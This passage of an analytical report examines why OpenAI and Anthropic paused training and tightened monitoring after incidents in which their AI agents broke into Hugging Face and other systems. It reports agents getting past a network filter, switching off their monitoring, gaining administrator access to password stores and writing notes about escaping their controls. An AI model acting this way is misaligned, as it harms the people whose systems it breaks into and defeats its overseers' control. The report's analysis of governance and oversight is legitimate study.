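| 109 (6 November) | The European Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic more questions | Staff time | None visible |
| 119 (16 November) | California sues OpenAI | Legal work, possible penalties | None visible |
| 137 (4 December) | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal probes | None yet | None visible |

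### What the companies gave up

OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then cleared these runs one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the announcement of 18 August, added that the company had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The announcement described this pause in the past tense, so it probably began in early August or before, although the public only heard of it on day 29. The largest planned training run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

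OpenAI said the new security rules had brought "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If a developer spent a hypothetical $1 billion a year on computing for such work, monitoring would add about $200 million. Two weeks of lost training is a one-time loss, but monitoring is a continuing expense, so it may be the larger sacrifice over time.

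Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it started its review. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and most of that training had resumed by the end of August. It now runs software that blocks agents' escape attempts and alerts a person, and it has asked outside testers to follow stricter rules. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of behaviour this serious, and it added tests aimed at such behaviour. The August post also describes moving about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but this was part of an effort Anthropic began in April, before anyone knew of the break-ins.

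Incidents continued after these measures. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models could operate tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. According to the Associated Press's account of the California complaint, OpenAI also reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to switch off their monitoring.

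Shelving a finished model is a bigger sacrifice than delaying a test, because the company gives up sales it was about to make. But Gray Swan's tracker of agent behaviour already included GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so OpenAI does not seem to have gone long without a successor.

### What legal and international action has cost so far

No fine, court order or cancelled contract over the break-ins had become public by 4 December. A European Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Congress had not acted either, although Roll Call reported that it received the AI Kill Switch Act on day 3.

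State officials moved quickly to have evidence preserved, but obtaining it was slower. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 4 August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything it had on the attack, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

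California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total only $400,000. If it counted one violation for each user OpenAI had misled about its testing, and there were a million such users, one entity alone would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices, which could matter more than the penalties. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

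The FTC's probe may not be a response to the Hugging Face attack. An official confirmed the probe to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. American and Chinese officials were also exploring their incident channel before July. The break-ins may have made the channel seem more urgent, but it has placed no burden on developers.

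European law may have had an effect that the table doesn't show. Reuters reported that both companies briefed the Commission before their July disclosures, when the Commission was about to gain the power to fine them. But Virkkunen said in November that the companies' reports did not give her staff a full picture, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A duty to report also cannot reveal incidents that developers miss, and Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

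### OpenAI's revenue and users

OpenAI's revenue appears to have kept growing. In mid-August, The Business Times put it at an annual rate of more than $40 billion. On 29 September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the rate near $70 billion, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. If both figures are right and measure revenue the same way, the rate grew by up to 75% in less than seven weeks.

Sales might have grown even faster without the break-ins. OpenAI started to release Astra in early September, which may have brought in customers who would otherwise have stayed away. The figures also don't show what happened to the number of users, because revenue can rise while people leave if the remaining customers pay more. Still, a serious boycott would probably have shown up in the revenue figures.

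The lack of a visible backlash fits the evidence from other markets, where customers mostly punish companies for harm to themselves. OpenAI said the attack had affected none of its customers' data, products or services. The training pauses did not interrupt sales of existing models either. In a September poll cited by the Associated Press, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but people can hold that view and keep paying for ChatGPT.

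Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the main victim, called on OpenAI to release full records of the attack and give Hugging Face users $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI said it would publish a technical report once its review was complete, but did not promise any money or computing power in the reply quoted by Shah (2026) in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*.

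### Did reputation work fastest?

The developers changed course within days, while regulators had fined nobody after four and a half months. The pauses are evidence of reputation's greater speed only if the companies stopped because they feared losing customers, staff, investors or partners, and they had several other reasons to stop.

The most immediate reason was security. A company whose agents have escaped has to fix the gap before it can safely run the same tests again, even if nobody else finds out. OpenAI's own systems were also at risk. In one case, according to Stanciuc's account of the complaint, its agents gained administrator access to important internal systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords. OpenAI announced its first restrictions within about a day of tracing the attack, before customers had much time to react.

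OpenAI's slowdown of Astra had a different cause. On 7 August, the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework required a slowdown in that case, and Astra had taken no part in the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so even this apparently voluntary step may have been partly due to the law.

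Fear of legal action could also explain part of the August pause. By the time OpenAI announced it, the Commission had gained its powers to investigate and fine, and the 15 attorneys general had sent their letter. Legal pressure explains the first restrictions less convincingly, because they came before both of these events.

Employees may have pushed for caution too. Dan Shipper, head of the media and software company Every, told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers because the problem was more widespread than they first thought. He does not work at a frontier lab, so this is second-hand. In the compliance condition, losing staff is part of the reputational penalty. If researchers forced the pause, reputation did work, but through people inside the company rather than its customers or the press.

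Anthropic's case is better evidence that publicity can change conduct. News of OpenAI's failure led Anthropic to look for similar failures of its own. It stopped its tests a week before the public knew that its models had broken into anything, so outrage over its own incidents can't have been the reason. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the Texas congressman who wants to pause advanced AI development, the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and nothing Anthropic told him suggests that its systems would ever have caught the incidents on their own. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have continued the same tests.

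Competition over reputation can also make companies less willing to admit to a pause, because a company that pauses publicly risks looking less safe than a rival that pauses quietly or not at all. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some of its training.

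The developers also controlled much of what the public learned. OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the Hugging Face attack, because the victim had already announced it and gone to the police. But if the figures in the California case are right, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of the times it lost control of its agents. Anthropic could probably have kept its incidents quiet for longer. It searched its records and published what it found, which exposed it to criticism that a company that hadn't searched would have avoided. If disclosure is voluntary, fear of bad publicity may therefore discourage developers from looking for incidents.

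### Evidence that would separate the causes

The most direct comparison is with OpenAI's unpublished incidents. If the company stopped similar work just as readily after incidents that nobody outside knew about, security concerns would explain most of what it did. If it stopped only when an incident was about to become public, fear of legal consequences or damage to its reputation would be a more likely explanation. The warning signs that OpenAI failed to act on before July are only weak evidence of outside pressure, because its staff may not have understood them or may have thought them minor.

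Dated internal records could show who proposed each pause and what reasons they gave. The records would distinguish a decision by the security team on the evening of 20 July from one that followed calls from lawyers or large customers. The attorneys general have told OpenAI to keep such records, and California may obtain them through its lawsuit.

Other developers' behaviour could also help explain why OpenAI tightened its controls. If Google DeepMind and Meta had similar gaps in their test environments but attracted less attention, they would have faced less public pressure. If they still tightened their controls as much as OpenAI did, that would suggest the danger itself was reason enough. To separate customers' influence from regulators', researchers would need to know whether business customers asked about the break-ins before renewing their contracts, and whether any moved to a rival.

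How long the new precautions last will also matter. OpenAI has a continuing reason to cut its monitoring, since that would free computing power for research and sales. If the company keeps the monitoring in place after the lawsuits end and press coverage fades, that would suggest it considers the monitoring worth the computing power for its own safety.
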